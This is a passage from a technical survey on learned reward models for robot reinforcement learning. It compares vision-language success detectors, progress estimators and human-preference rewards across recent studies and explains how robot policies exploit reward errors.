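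Baumli and colleagues trained agents, starting from random policies, to find, lift and place objects in a simulated house and to open apps on a simulated phone. The agents' true performance rose along with the detector's reward. Larger CLIP models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, gave more accurate rewards and better agents. Describing the goal as a screenshot of the app on Android worked better than using the command to open it, perhaps because CLIP learned from captions, which describe images rather than give commands.

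Within their training budget, Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking, by which they meant true reward falling while the detector's reward keeps rising. This definition would not count a case like the cabinet task, where success and wrong-object failures rose together.

The field has grown quickly since. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) surveys 114 methods and tests 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. Its test cases check whether an evaluator can distinguish motion from its effect, a satisfied constraint from a broken one, and a condition that still holds from one that the robot achieved and then lost. They also include camera views that hide the part of the scene needed to judge the task, in which case a detector should not report success.

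### Making failures out of successes

Public robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, which give a detector few examples of failure. *RoboReward* created artificial failures from these demonstrations in two ways. First, it kept the video and changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot, and as a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf. One language model described each video and planned instructions that the video would satisfy to different degrees, another wrote them, and the first checked the results. Second, it cut successful videos short, before the robot finished the task.

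The labels run from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for meeting every requirement. A 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement, and a 3 means it missed a major one or several. The team added recordings from RoboArena, a project where people score robot policies on real tasks, so the training set also included natural failures. They then fine-tuned the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, on 45,072 scored examples.

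The evaluation covered 22 models and 2,831 further examples that people had checked. The 8-billion-parameter RoboReward had the lowest mean absolute error, meaning its scores were off by the fewest points on average, at 0.67. GPT-5 mini followed at 0.69. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained specifically for reasoning about robots, came 11th at 0.91. Newer general models have since replaced those tested, so the results are weak evidence of how the best ones perform now. RoboReward's accuracy also varied by dataset, with an average error of 0.10 points on one pick-and-place dataset and 1.39 on one with a two-armed robot.

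When artificial failures were left out of the training data, the smaller model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45. But outside the RoboArena part, the benchmark's own failures were artificial too, so the test favoured models trained on similar examples. On RoboArena, where the failures are natural, the error was 0.80 without artificial failures in training and 0.81 with them. Artificial failures still show a robot moving competently. They don't show errors such as a gripper slipping off a handle, which are common while a policy is training.

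The team then used the larger RoboReward model to train a real arm on two tasks that were not in the model's training data. The arm started with a policy pretrained on demonstrations, and the model scored each episode once, at the end. The table shows success over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
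| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward thus provided most of the benefit of a human judge on the drawer and somewhat less on the monkey. In RoboReward's simulation experiments, a reward model's accuracy on stored episodes had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of the policy it trained. Zhang and colleagues found a weaker link when they used vision-language models to check individual steps. One likely reason for the difference is that the RoboReward test mostly compared checkpoints of one model, which probably make similar kinds of mistakes. Models from different developers can have the same average error but very different weaknesses.

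*RoboReward* also documents three errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on real recordings. The model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but only 2 to an attempt that opened the drawer. In the third case, it gave 5 although the monkey was apparently still hanging above the towel.

The researchers then had the model describe the videos in detail. It correctly identified objects, including the drawer, the handle and the label on a can in the background, but made mistakes about the events that decided the outcome. It described the gripper in the first video closing around the handle and pulling, which never happened. It may have filled in what usually happens when a gripper approaches a handle. Its description of the second video stopped with the gripper about to grasp, leaving out the opening of the drawer. *D&A* (2026) proposes a reward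 model that separates describing a video from assessing it. This should make such errors easier to locate, but an assessment based on a grasp that never happened would still be wrong.

### A separate output for success

*Robometer* is built on the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. It inserts a special marker after each video frame, and small added networks convert the model's internal state at that marker into an estimate of progress and a probability of success. Both depend only on the frames up to that point, so the model can score an episode while it is still running.

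For a successful recording, the progress label rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the video, and the success label switches from 0 to 1 when the task is completed. Recordings often continue after the robot has finished, so the team watched ten from each dataset to estimate when the task usually ends. When a video shows a different task from the one in the instruction, the progress label is 0 throughout. Training also uses failed attempts, by comparing them with better ones.

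Training for the success output excludes frames just before completion, because they are hard to label. This keeps wrong labels out of the training set, but it also removes hard negatives, such as a block held just above the drawer.

The designers tested Robometer on a real arm controlled by pi-zero, a pretrained general-purpose robot policy. In the first task, the arm had to lift a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on the table. In the second, it had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on, and Robometer's success output also determined when to move on to the lid. Training left pi-zero unchanged and adjusted only the noise fed into it, which steers the policy among movements it can already make. This took 10,000 time steps, or about 40 minutes on the bowl task, and each result comes from 20 trials.

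| Task | Before training | After training with RoboReward 4B | After training with Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Corn, then lid | 20% | 20% | 70% |

The success reports during the bowl training explain much of the gap. RoboReward reported success correctly 6 times and falsely 45 times, a precision of 12%. Robometer reported success correctly 18 times and never falsely. RoboReward's false reports often came while the arm was handling the wrong object. On the corn task, pi-zero tended to drop the corn beside the pot. RoboReward often classified this as success, so the robot moved on to the lid, and the trained policy ended up dropping corn in various parts of the dish rack.

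The comparison was somewhat unfair to RoboReward. Its developers trained it to score finished episodes, and in their own robot experiment it scored each episode once. Here it scored each episode repeatedly while the robot was still acting, and a single score of 5 ended the episode, so there were many chances for a false positive. The experiment also used the smaller, less accurate version of RoboReward. The gap on the bowl task, 17 successes against 11, could partly be luck. The gap on the corn task, 14 against 4, is much harder to attribute to luck.

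Robometer's zero false positives do not carry over to the simulated cabinet, where it accepted most attempts on the wrong drawer as successes. Two drawers in one cabinet may differ only in position, whereas a bowl looks different from the other objects on a cluttered table.

### Repairing the instruction

Giving an existing model a better instruction takes fewer resources than training a new one. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* tries this remedy after the nut-assembly failure described earlier, in which the policy's reward kept rising while its true success rate stayed at zero.

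The repair, called Demo2Reward, takes place before policy training and needs only 3 to 10 successful demonstrations, with labels for when the task is complete:

1. The software cuts each demonstration at every time step, which produces many clips of unfinished attempts and some of finished ones.
2. The detector judges all the clips using the current instruction.
3. A second vision-language model receives the instruction and some of the detector's mistakes, and proposes a new instruction.
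4. The software keeps the new instruction if it improves the detector's score on the clips.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat 100 times.

The score is

true negative rate + 0.01 × recall

where the true negative rate is the share of unfinished clips that the detector rejects. The formula strongly favours avoiding false positives. A perfect detector scores 1.01, but one that rejects everything already scores 1.00, so the search can get stuck on an instruction that never yields a reward. The researchers therefore ran ten searches per task and kept the best instruction.

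The table shows the effect on a simulated task in which an arm has to move a can.

| | Original instruction | Optimised instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Finished clips accepted | 100% | 68.8% |
| Unfinished clips accepted | 26.1% | 0% |
| J (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate) | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The optimised instruction trained a much better policy, although its lower J would have made the learning signal slightly weaker if errors were random. The detector judged each episode only once, so repeated checks can't explain the difference. More likely, the false positives were systematic, because the original instruction led the detector to accept a can that the arm had only picked up, and the policy could learn to stop there.

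Demo2Reward also raised success rates by up to 40% on four Meta-World tasks, including nut assembly. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the trained policy did about as well as one trained with a hand-written success test. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

Many of the best instructions add visible details, such as that the nut is a grey circular object, or state which small misalignments to ignore. One oddly calls a blue stick red, apparently because the model perceives the stick next to the gripper as red. An instruction tuned so closely to one model and one camera view could stop working if the lighting changes, and the researchers warn that it may overfit the few demonstrations. The clips also come only from successful attempts, in which the robot never handles the wrong object, so they can reveal that the detector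 reports success too early but not that it accepts the wrong object.

### Same video, different words

Demo2Reward works because these models are sensitive to wording, but that sensitivity is also a fault, because a detector should give the same video the same score under two instructions that mean the same thing. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,390 recordings of real robots with 21,673 paraphrased instructions, about nine per recording. The paraphrases changed individual words, changed the grammar, or switched between describing the action and describing the goal.

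Rewording alone could change the verdict on a video from failure to success. The problem was widespread in both commercial and open models and grew as the paraphrases differed more from the original. Neither larger models nor written-out reasoning reliably reduced it. Models trained specifically to score robot behaviour were much less sensitive to rewording.

In most policy training the instruction stays fixed, so phrasing doesn't make scores vary between episodes. But an engineer may unknowingly choose a natural phrasing that makes the detector accept a common failure. Scoring a few dozen recorded attempts under several phrasings would expose some of these cases with little effort. It would miss errors that all the phrasings share, such as higher scores for the wrong drawer.

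### Training on clumsy behaviour

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) presents a model intended to be the only source of reward for a robot that starts with random movements. At each scored time step, the model receives the instruction, the first frame, some recent frames and its own previous estimate. It writes a short account of what has changed and whether the change helps, then gives a progress value from −100 to 100, which is scaled to produce the reward.

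Its training data include clumsy behaviour as well as skilled demonstrations. In simulation, the researchers interrupted successful demonstrations with random actions, after which the robot either recovered or the episode ended. They calculated the correct progress from the distances between the gripper, the object and the goal. Real videos lacked these measurements, so the researchers played stretches of them backwards and lowered the progress labels to match. In total, they produced 1.2 million examples of reasoning from about 41,000 videos. After ordinary fine-tuning, they trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate progress estimates.

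Robots learned 24 of 40 new tasks across four simulators and a real arm with SOLE-R1 as the only reward, without demonstrations or a true success signal. They learned fewer than ten with each of the competing models, including Robometer, RoboReward, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Schroeder and colleagues also report that SOLE-R1 was much harder to exploit. Policies trained with the general-purpose models as rewards quickly found behaviour that scored well without accomplishing the task.

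Learning from random movements is a demanding test because the policy behaves far more strangely than a pretrained one. Still, the robots failed to learn 16 of the 40 tasks, and exploitation could still emerge in longer training even though these tests showed resistance to it. It is also unclear how much the written reasoning helps. Jeung and colleagues found that reasoning did not reliably make models robust to changes in wording, so the examples of clumsy behaviour may matter more.

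### Why Robometer succeeded in one test and failed in another

Robometer helped a real arm improve from 20% to 85% success, but when Zhang and colleagues used it to train policies from scratch on 75 simulated tasks, average success was 4.4%. RoboReward reached 8.1%, and SOLE-R1 was the best of the five progress models at 11.8%. RoboReward had done worse than Robometer in the bowl experiment, but the two tests differed in almost every respect.

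| | Robometer's bowl experiment | Zhang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Pretrained, 20% success | Random |
| What training changes | Noise fed into a frozen policy | The whole policy |
| Behaviour to be scored | Purposeful attempts | Initially random movement |
| Use of the model | Progress added to a penalty of 1 per step; a success report ends the episode | Progress estimates as the reward |

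The starting policy is the most obvious difference, but it can't be the whole explanation. An arm that succeeds in one attempt out of five produces about four successes in its first 20 episodes, and the reward only has to make them more frequent. A random policy may never produce one. However, in Zhang and colleagues' test, a policy trained with a correct reward given only at the end of the task had the same difficulty and still averaged 8.8%, twice as much as with Robometer. A graded score is supposed to make the first success easier to find, so Robometer's scores must often have been uninformative or misleading.

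The likely reason is that untrained policies behave unlike anything in Robometer's training data, which mainly show people and trained policies attempting tasks. Unfamiliar scenery is a less convincing explanation, because Robometer had trained on recordings from Meta-World, one of the three benchmarks in Zhang and colleagues' test, yet policies trained from scratch there with its reward averaged only 5.5%. On new successful recordings from Meta-World, Robometer's progress estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with elapsed time, which shows that it can follow a competent robot but not that it can judge random movement.

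The training method determines which states the policy can reach. Steering pi-zero through its noise input keeps the arm close to movements that pi-zero would make anyway. Proximal policy optimisation, which Zhang and colleagues used, can change every action, so it can reach many more states that the success detector scores wrongly. But steering doesn't protect against mistakes that the starting policy already makes. In the cabinet experiments, wrong-drawer failures could rise sharply even when training changed only the choice of noise.

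The bowl experiment also benefited from how it used the score. Every step carried a penalty, so the robot could earn a positive reward only by triggering a success report. An inflated progress estimate at an unfinished step therefore did limited harm. When the progress estimate is itself the reward, a policy can gain reward from any state that the model overrates.

Two other results help to separate these explanations. *Robometer* trained a version of its model on successful and failed attempts from the LIBERO simulator, then used it to train policies from scratch on two new tasks there, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. The policies learned with a quarter to a half of the experience that a correct sparse reward required. Both tasks were easy enough that policies trained with the sparse reward eventually reached nearly 100% success, but the result shows that policies can succeed from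 a random start. Conversely, RoboReward produced no successful policies on the four Meta-World tasks in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, even though training started from a policy that had learned from demonstrations.

A pretrained starting policy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. More of these results fit an explanation based on how closely the reward model's training data matched the behaviour it had to score. The match was close for Robometer on the bowl task and in LIBERO, but poor for Robometer with random policies and for RoboReward in the simulated Meta-World tasks, since RoboReward had trained only on real robots. None of the experiments changed one factor at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

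## Comparison with rewards learned from human preferences

The detectors described so far learn from single attempts labeled as complete or incomplete, for example by whether the block is in the drawer. A network can also learn a reward from many comparisons in which people watch two attempts and choose the better one. This preference-based reward can rank two failures, which completion labels can't do, and it can cover qualities such as care that have no clear point of completion. But it has no built-in threshold for counting a task as finished, and policies exploit its errors too.

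### From two clips to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the procedure that much later work builds on. A person watches two clips of the robot's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and either picks the better one, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them. The software discards pairs that the person declines to compare.

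A reward network assigns a number to every time step. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips, the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores, predicts that the person will choose the first clip with probability

P = σ(R₁ − R₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

Equal totals give a probability of 0.5. If the totals are 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82.

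The loss for a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the person's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.20 if the person chose the first clip and 1.70 if they chose the second. Training reduces the average loss by raising the rewards in the chosen clips and lowering them in the rejected ones, with the largest changes where the prediction was most wrong. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95, so one careless answer can't force an extreme reward.

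The policy trains on the learned reward and produces new behaviour, which supplies new clips for the person to compare. To choose the pairs, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks on different samples of the answers and asked about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Singh and colleagues, working with success classifiers, likewise got better results by asking about the highest-scoring state than by asking about the most uncertain one.

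### How much information a label contains

Suppose a person has three clips of the drawer task to judge.

| Clip | Completion label | Rank from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The arm never reaches the block (far miss) | 0 | 3 |
| The block lands on the drawer's edge (near miss) | 0 | 2 |
| The block lands in the drawer (success) | 1 | 1 |

Given one clip of a success, one of a near miss and one of a far miss, completion labels separate the success from the two misses but treat the misses alike. Two human comparisons, success over near miss and near miss over far miss, are enough to put all three clips in order. However, the comparisons alone don't show whether any clip is a success. A person would also prefer an arm that lifts a block to one that only reaches for it, and the reaching arm to an idle one, even though none of them has finished the task.

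A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information, and less when one answer is much more likely. If a policy succeeds in 2% of its attempts, a completion label contains only 0.14 bits on average, while a comparison between two failures can contain close to a full bit. Comparisons therefore have the clearest advantage early in training, when most attempts fail. They can also be useful near the end, when nearly every attempt succeeds but some are clumsier than others.

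Comparisons take more work than completion labels, though. A person can label 100 attempts with 100 answers, but ordering them completely takes at least 525 comparisons, since there are about 2⁵²⁵ possible orders, and each comparison means watching two clips. A reward network can learn something useful without a complete order, so the total work depends on how many comparisons it needs and how long each one takes.

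### The missing zero point

Comparisons between clips determine differences between rewards but not the reward's zero point. If both clips last k steps, adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds k·c to both totals, R₁ and R₂. The difference R₁ − R₂ and every predicted choice stay the same, so the comparisons fit the original and shifted rewards equally well.

If all episodes have the same length, the shift adds the same amount to each episode's return and doesn't affect which policy is best. It matters when success ends the episode. Suppose a preference-based reward has the values from the earlier hovering example, where 50 steps above the drawer earn 20 and finishing at once earns 1. Subtracting 0.5 from every step changes these returns to −5 and 0.5, so training now favours finishing. If failures also end the episode, subtracting much more can make failing early the better choice.

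A success detector avoids this ambiguity because its labels define 0 as "not complete" and 1 as "complete". The raw score can still encourage hovering, but applying a threshold removes that incentive. A preference-based reward has no natural threshold, so it can't be used to decide when to end an episode or advance the step index unless someone supplies at least a few completion labels to mark the reward level that counts as finished.

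Christiano and colleagues normalised their rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread, because preference comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. They also removed episode endings that depended on the robot's behaviour, such as stopping when it fell over, because these give away information about the task. Removing them also made the choice of zero point harmless. In a task that ends on success, a mean of zero gives any better-than-average state a positive reward, so a robot could collect more reward by staying near the drawer than by finishing the task.

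### The 2017 results and their exploits

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, mostly about movement, and seven Atari games. The policies never received the true reward. With 700 comparisons per robot task, they nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. Human answers were usually only slightly less useful than answers a program computed from the true reward, although each human result comes from a single training run. The Atari games took 5,500 human comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. People needed three to five seconds per answer, and between 30 minutes and five hours per task.

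The method also worked where nobody had a formula for the reward. With 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright. A completion label on a single image would help little here, because a robot standing upright after a backflip looks the same as one that never moved.

On one task, human comparisons clearly beat the program's. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, and these preferences guided learning better than the true reward's bonus for standing. People's answers can include useful guidance that the true reward leaves out, which makes it harder to attribute such results to the comparison format.

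Preference-based rewards proved as exploitable as a frozen classifier. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward network learned only part of the true reward, and policies exploited the parts it had missed. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. New comparisons during training can correct such an error because they cover the behaviour the policy has since learned.

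OpenAI's 2017 announcement of the work described a different kind of failure, in which the people judging the robot were fooled. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the error, and completion labels based on that view would also have been wrong.

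Christiano and colleagues' 700 comparisons can't be weighed directly against the 25 to 75 answers per task that VICE-RAQ needed on a real arm. VICE-RAQ also used 80 success images per task and treated every state the robot visited as a negative. Those automatic labels are available only for tasks with a recognisable final state, which running and backflips lack. VICE-RAQ also reused old experience from a replay buffer, while Christiano and colleagues used an algorithm that relies on fresh experience, so their reward had to score far more behaviour correctly. They also didn't look for how few comparisons would have been enough.

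### Changing only the type of feedback

A fairer test keeps the tasks and the policy training the same and changes only the feedback. Christiano and colleagues ran one such test, training the reward network either on comparisons or on each clip's true total reward. On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers had limited the rewards to a narrow range, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

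Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, found less reason to favour comparisons. They simulated six types of feedback, including comparisons, ratings from 1 to 10, demonstrations and corrections. They trained reward models on 10,000 examples of each type and used those models to train policies in ten simulated environments. Other types of feedback matched or surpassed comparisons across these environments. A reward model's correlation with the true reward also poorly predicted how well the resulting policy performed, as earlier results on success detectors would suggest.

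Unlike yes-or-no completion labels, these ratings can separate a near miss from a far miss, and a ten-level rating can contain up to 3.3 bits. Only one of the ten environments was a robot manipulation task. The study therefore weakens the general case for comparisons but doesn't show how they would perform against completion labels.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why the best type of feedback depends on the task. In a small grid world, ratings reliably identified the goal but gave little information about the squares around it. Comparisons covered more of the grid but could give a high reward to squares the agent often crossed on its way to the goal. A robot trained on such a reward might stop partway to the goal, as in the hovering example. With equal numbers of each, comparisons trained better policies than ratings in three grid worlds but worse ones in three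 control tasks. Combining both with demonstrations and stop signals gave the best or nearly the best policy in four of the six environments. In this study too, all the feedback was simulated.

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same vision-language model in three ways: to judge whether the task was complete, to judge whether the current image or an earlier one was closer to the goal, and to estimate progress. They then used each version as a reward to improve the same starting robot policy on simulated manipulation tasks.

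| Reward | Success after training |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| Completion | 57.0% |
| Comparison with an earlier image | 56.6% |
| Progress | 58.9% |
| Sum of all three | 55.3% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

The completion and comparison rewards are practically tied. Wu and colleagues trained only one policy per reward, and its success rate varied by one to three points between evaluation runs, so even the progress reward's lead is uncertain. Adding the three rewards together didn't help, which is unsurprising because nothing ensured that their scales matched. The comparison reward was much slower than the completion reward, taking about seven seconds per query instead of a third of a second, because the model wrote a short explanation before it answered.

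This comparison reward can be exploited because it gives +1 if the current image is closer to the goal and −1 if it is farther away, whatever the size of the change. A robot could move the block towards the drawer over ten checks, earning 10, then pull it all the way back between two checks, losing only 1, and repeat. Potential-based shaping prevents this because moving the block back loses as much reward as moving it forward earned.

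The labels in this experiment came from the order of video frames, on the assumption that later frames are closer to the goal. No person judged completion or compared images, so the result concerns the form of the reward and doesn't show the relative value of human answers.

### Comparing whole attempts and comparing moments

General reward models for robots often combine comparisons with other labels. *Robometer* predicts progress and success, and also which of two videos better completes the instruction. The progress labels fix the scale, and the comparisons let the model learn from failed attempts that have no progress labels. Both videos always have eight frames so that the network can't use length as a sign of quality.

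To measure what the comparisons contributed, the developers trained versions without them. They tested each version on recordings of attempts in new scenes, which people had sorted for each task into failed, partly successful and successful. Kendall's τ measures how well a version's ranking agrees with this order, as the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Training | Ranking agreement (τ) | Mean score gap between successes and failures | Correlation with time in successful videos |
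|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | .31 | .08 | .93 |
| With comparisons | .54 | .24 | .95 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | .64 | .32 | .94 |

Without ties, a τ of .31 would mean that about 66% of pairs were in the right order, and .64 would mean about 82%. The last column hardly changes. A model trained only on progress labels could follow a successful attempt very well, yet it scored failures almost as high as successes, which testing on successful videos alone would not have revealed.

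The software paired the training videos automatically, and no person compared them. It matched a success with a failure at the same task, a video of the right task with one of another task, or a normal video with one that runs partly backwards. A success paired with a failure contains the same information as two completion labels. The ablation therefore shows that failures and a ranking objective improve a reward model, but it provides no evidence that human preferences are better than human completion labels.

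Comparing two whole attempts also doesn't show which moments made one better. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Event2Reward* that this is a serious flaw when the reward depends on changes from one step to the next. A robot that drops a cup and picks it up again may still succeed, and a preference for the whole attempt doesn't single out the drop. *Event2Reward* instead uses events such as drops, stalls and recoveries, marked by people and a vision-language model. These marks order moments within one attempt, so progress just after the drop must be lower than just before it, and lower than after the robot has recovered the cup.

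If p is the predicted progress after the drop, the training penalty is

max(0, p − min(p_before, p_after) + m)²

where m is the required margin. With values of 0.6 before the drop and 0.65 after the recovery, and a margin of 0.1, a prediction of 0.7 right after the drop gives a penalty of 0.04. A prediction of 0.45 gives none. Nobody has to decide how much progress the robot lost.

Nie and colleagues compared three ways of continuing to train the same reward model and used each version to train policies on four simulated tasks. The average success rate over the course of training was 19.6% with progress labels alone, 19.4% with preferences between whole attempts added, and 36.7% with relations between moments added. The last two versions used the same extra attempts. With the extra data but no relation penalty, the average was 19.1%, so the relations themselves must account for most of the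 gain.

This seems to conflict with *Robometer*, where comparisons between whole videos helped a lot. But the *Robometer* ablation mainly measured how well the model ranked whole attempts, which is what such comparisons train, while Nie and colleagues measured how well a policy learned from small changes in the score. *Robometer* also reports that policies learned faster with comparisons and failures on two simulated tasks, so the effect probably depends on the task and on how the reward uses the score. Nie and colleagues also compared their own method with a version of preference training that they set up themselves.

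In the same study, a version trained on relations alone satisfied 58.9% of the relations in new recordings, compared with 54.5% for the combined version. But without a set scale, its scores varied by only 0.002 within an attempt, far too little to guide a policy. The combined version's scores varied by 0.51.

On real arms, the full system reached 60.0% success on three insertion tasks after 30 minutes of training, compared with 37.8% for Robometer and 23.3% for a reward given only on completion. A person spent about one minute per task marking the events in five attempts. The system still needed a separate reward for completing the task, and used the learned progress only as the potential in a shaping term.

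### Quality that completion labels miss

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), policies trained on success labels put the items on a table in the right places but often dropped the plates from a height. A completion label counts this as a success unless the definition of success excludes it.

A single overall preference doesn't solve the problem, because it mixes qualities that can conflict. In one task, a robot had to move toast from a tray to a plate. The robot might use its gripper's fingers in one attempt, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula but drop the toast in another. Two people could reasonably prefer different attempts, and so could one person on different days.

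Torne and colleagues therefore let people name the qualities that matter, such as speed, hygiene or the placement of the cup, and choose the better attempt on each. The reward model takes a video and the name of a quality as input, and learns a separate score for each quality through the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The policy then learns to imitate all the attempts, good and bad, with their scores written into its instruction. To get good behaviour from the trained policy, an engineer writes high scores into the instruction. After each round, people compare new attempts, and the policy trains again.

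The table shows the success rates on a real arm, in per cent, from 20 trials per task and method.

| Training | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 68 | 15 | 10 | 33 | 31 |
| Filtered imitation | 65 | 30 | 25 | 29 | 37 |
| One overall preference per pair, same pairs | 64 | 0 | 25 | 43 | 33 |
| One overall preference per pair, more pairs | 77 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 34 |
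| Separate preferences for each quality | 94 | 70 | 55 | 81 | 75 |

The filter in the second row kept the robot's own attempts that were labeled successful and added them to the demonstrations. Torne and colleagues don't state who assigned those labels. If people did, the filter is the simplest use of human completion labels. It did about as well as a single overall preference, and separate preferences did about twice as well as either.

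The bowl task favours the new method because it tests whether an engineer can direct the policy to one of three bowls by asking for a high score on that bowl. The method's advantage doesn't depend on that task, since the averages without it are 73% for separate preferences, 40% for filtered imitation and 39% for the better of the two single-preference methods.

The method used far more human judgments than the filter. For the table task, people compared 325 pairs on five qualities, for a total of 1,625 judgments, while the filter needed at most 270 success labels, one per attempt. But extra judgments alone don't explain the result. The method in the fourth row used about as many judgments as the one in the last row on three of the tasks, and on the shorts task people spent more time on single preferences than on preferences for separate qualities. Asking about several qualities at once also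 saves time because the person watches each pair only once, and each judgment took a little over half as long as a single preference.

The filter and the preference methods also trained their policies differently, so it is hard to attribute the difference in results to the labels alone. Policy training can matter a lot. In one simulated task, a robot had to put two objects in the right containers, in the right order, without dropping them. With the reward learned from separate preferences, the method described above succeeded in 84% of attempts. When Torne and colleagues kept the reward training the same but weighted the training examples by the learned reward's average score, success fell to 18%.

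The same simulated experiments also come closest to a matched comparison of completion labels and preferences. One method learned from success and failure labels, with a penalty for each step, and then trained its policy in the same kind of way as the preference methods.

| Reward | Two objects in order: success | Nut on peg: success |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 17% | 89% |
| One overall preference, fewer comparisons | 73% | 89% |
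| One overall preference, more comparisons | 79% | 95% |

On the first task, where few of the recorded attempts succeeded completely, preferences worked far better than success labels. The smaller set contained only 70 comparisons. On the second task, where imitation alone already succeeded 73% of the time, the results were about equal. One would expect this if success labels contain little information when successes are rare. The test isn't perfectly matched, because the success labels produced a separate value for every step and the preferences produced one score for the whole attempt.

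None of these teams collected completion labels and comparisons for the same attempts, with equal human time spent on each, and then trained the same policy on each set. Their results therefore don't show how much human time each method needs to reach a given success rate.

People's criteria also changed as the robot improved. When it was learning to fold shorts, they first judged whether each fold happened at all, and later judged wrinkles and alignment. A success detector trained at the start would keep rewarding folds that met the early standard until someone relabelled its examples. The drawback of a changing standard is that "better" means different things in early and late comparisons.

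### Using both signals

Preferences can correct a reward that engineers already have. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models* (a different team from the one behind *Grana*), split the reward into two parts:

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a)

Here r₀ is a fixed prior reward, such as minus the distance from the gripper to the object, and r′ is a correction that a network learns from comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula uses their sum, so the network only has to correct the prior where it doesn't match people's choices. The correction lies between −1 and 1 at each step, and the software scales the prior to a similar size.

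In most of the experiments, a program made the comparisons from the simulator's true reward. On a button-pressing task, when the researchers sharply cut the number of comparisons, the new method still succeeded at least 85% of the time with hand-written or machine-written priors, while the standard method without a prior fell below 60%. With 10% of the comparisons wrong, success was 98.8% with a hand-written prior and 16.0% without one. With 15% wrong, success fell to 46.0% with the prior and 2.3% without it, so a good prior reduces the harm from mistaken answers but doesn't remove it.

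Cao and colleagues also ran a test with five volunteers, who made 400 comparisons while a simulated arm learned to open a window. The arm learned faster and more reliably with the prior, but the volunteers could see each clip's total reward as a reference, so their answers weren't based only on what they saw the robot do. On a real arm, policies trained in simulation picked up an object and carried it to a target in 95% of trials, compared with 0% for the standard method after the same amount of training. A program again supplied the comparisons for this test.

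None of their priors was a success detector, but a detector's output could be used as one. The learned correction would need to be scaled carefully against the detector's reward, because a correction of 0.1 per step would make 50 steps of hovering worth 5, compared with a single reward of 1 for completion.

Potential-based shaping is a safer way to combine a completion reward with a score learned from comparisons. The completion reward remains the base reward, and the score serves as the potential Φ. Comparisons don't determine the score's zero point, but this can't change which policy is best if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. Adding a constant c to the potential everywhere else then lowers the return of every episode from a given start by c, however long the episode lasts. Event2Reward uses its progress estimates as a potential in this way.

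But a shaping term that leaves the best policy unchanged can't teach the robot to be careful. If dropping the plates and setting them down gently both count as success, both remain equally good under the shaped reward. To change that, quality has to affect the reward itself. One option is to count it only after success:

reward = success × (1 + w × quality)

Here success is 0 or 1, quality is a preference-based score scaled between 0 and 1, and w sets the weight given to quality. A failed attempt gets zero reward, however gracefully the robot moved, as long as the success detector classifies it as a failure.

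With a larger w, training lets the robot give up more successes for better ones. Suppose a careful policy succeeds 80% of the time with a quality of 0.9, and a careless one succeeds 95% of the time with a quality of 0.2. With w = 0.5, the careful policy earns 1.16 on average and the careless one earns 1.05, so training favours the careful policy. With w = 0.2, they earn 0.94 and 0.99, so training favours the careless one. A false positive still earns the full reward for success, plus a bonus if the robot closed the empty drawer smoothly.
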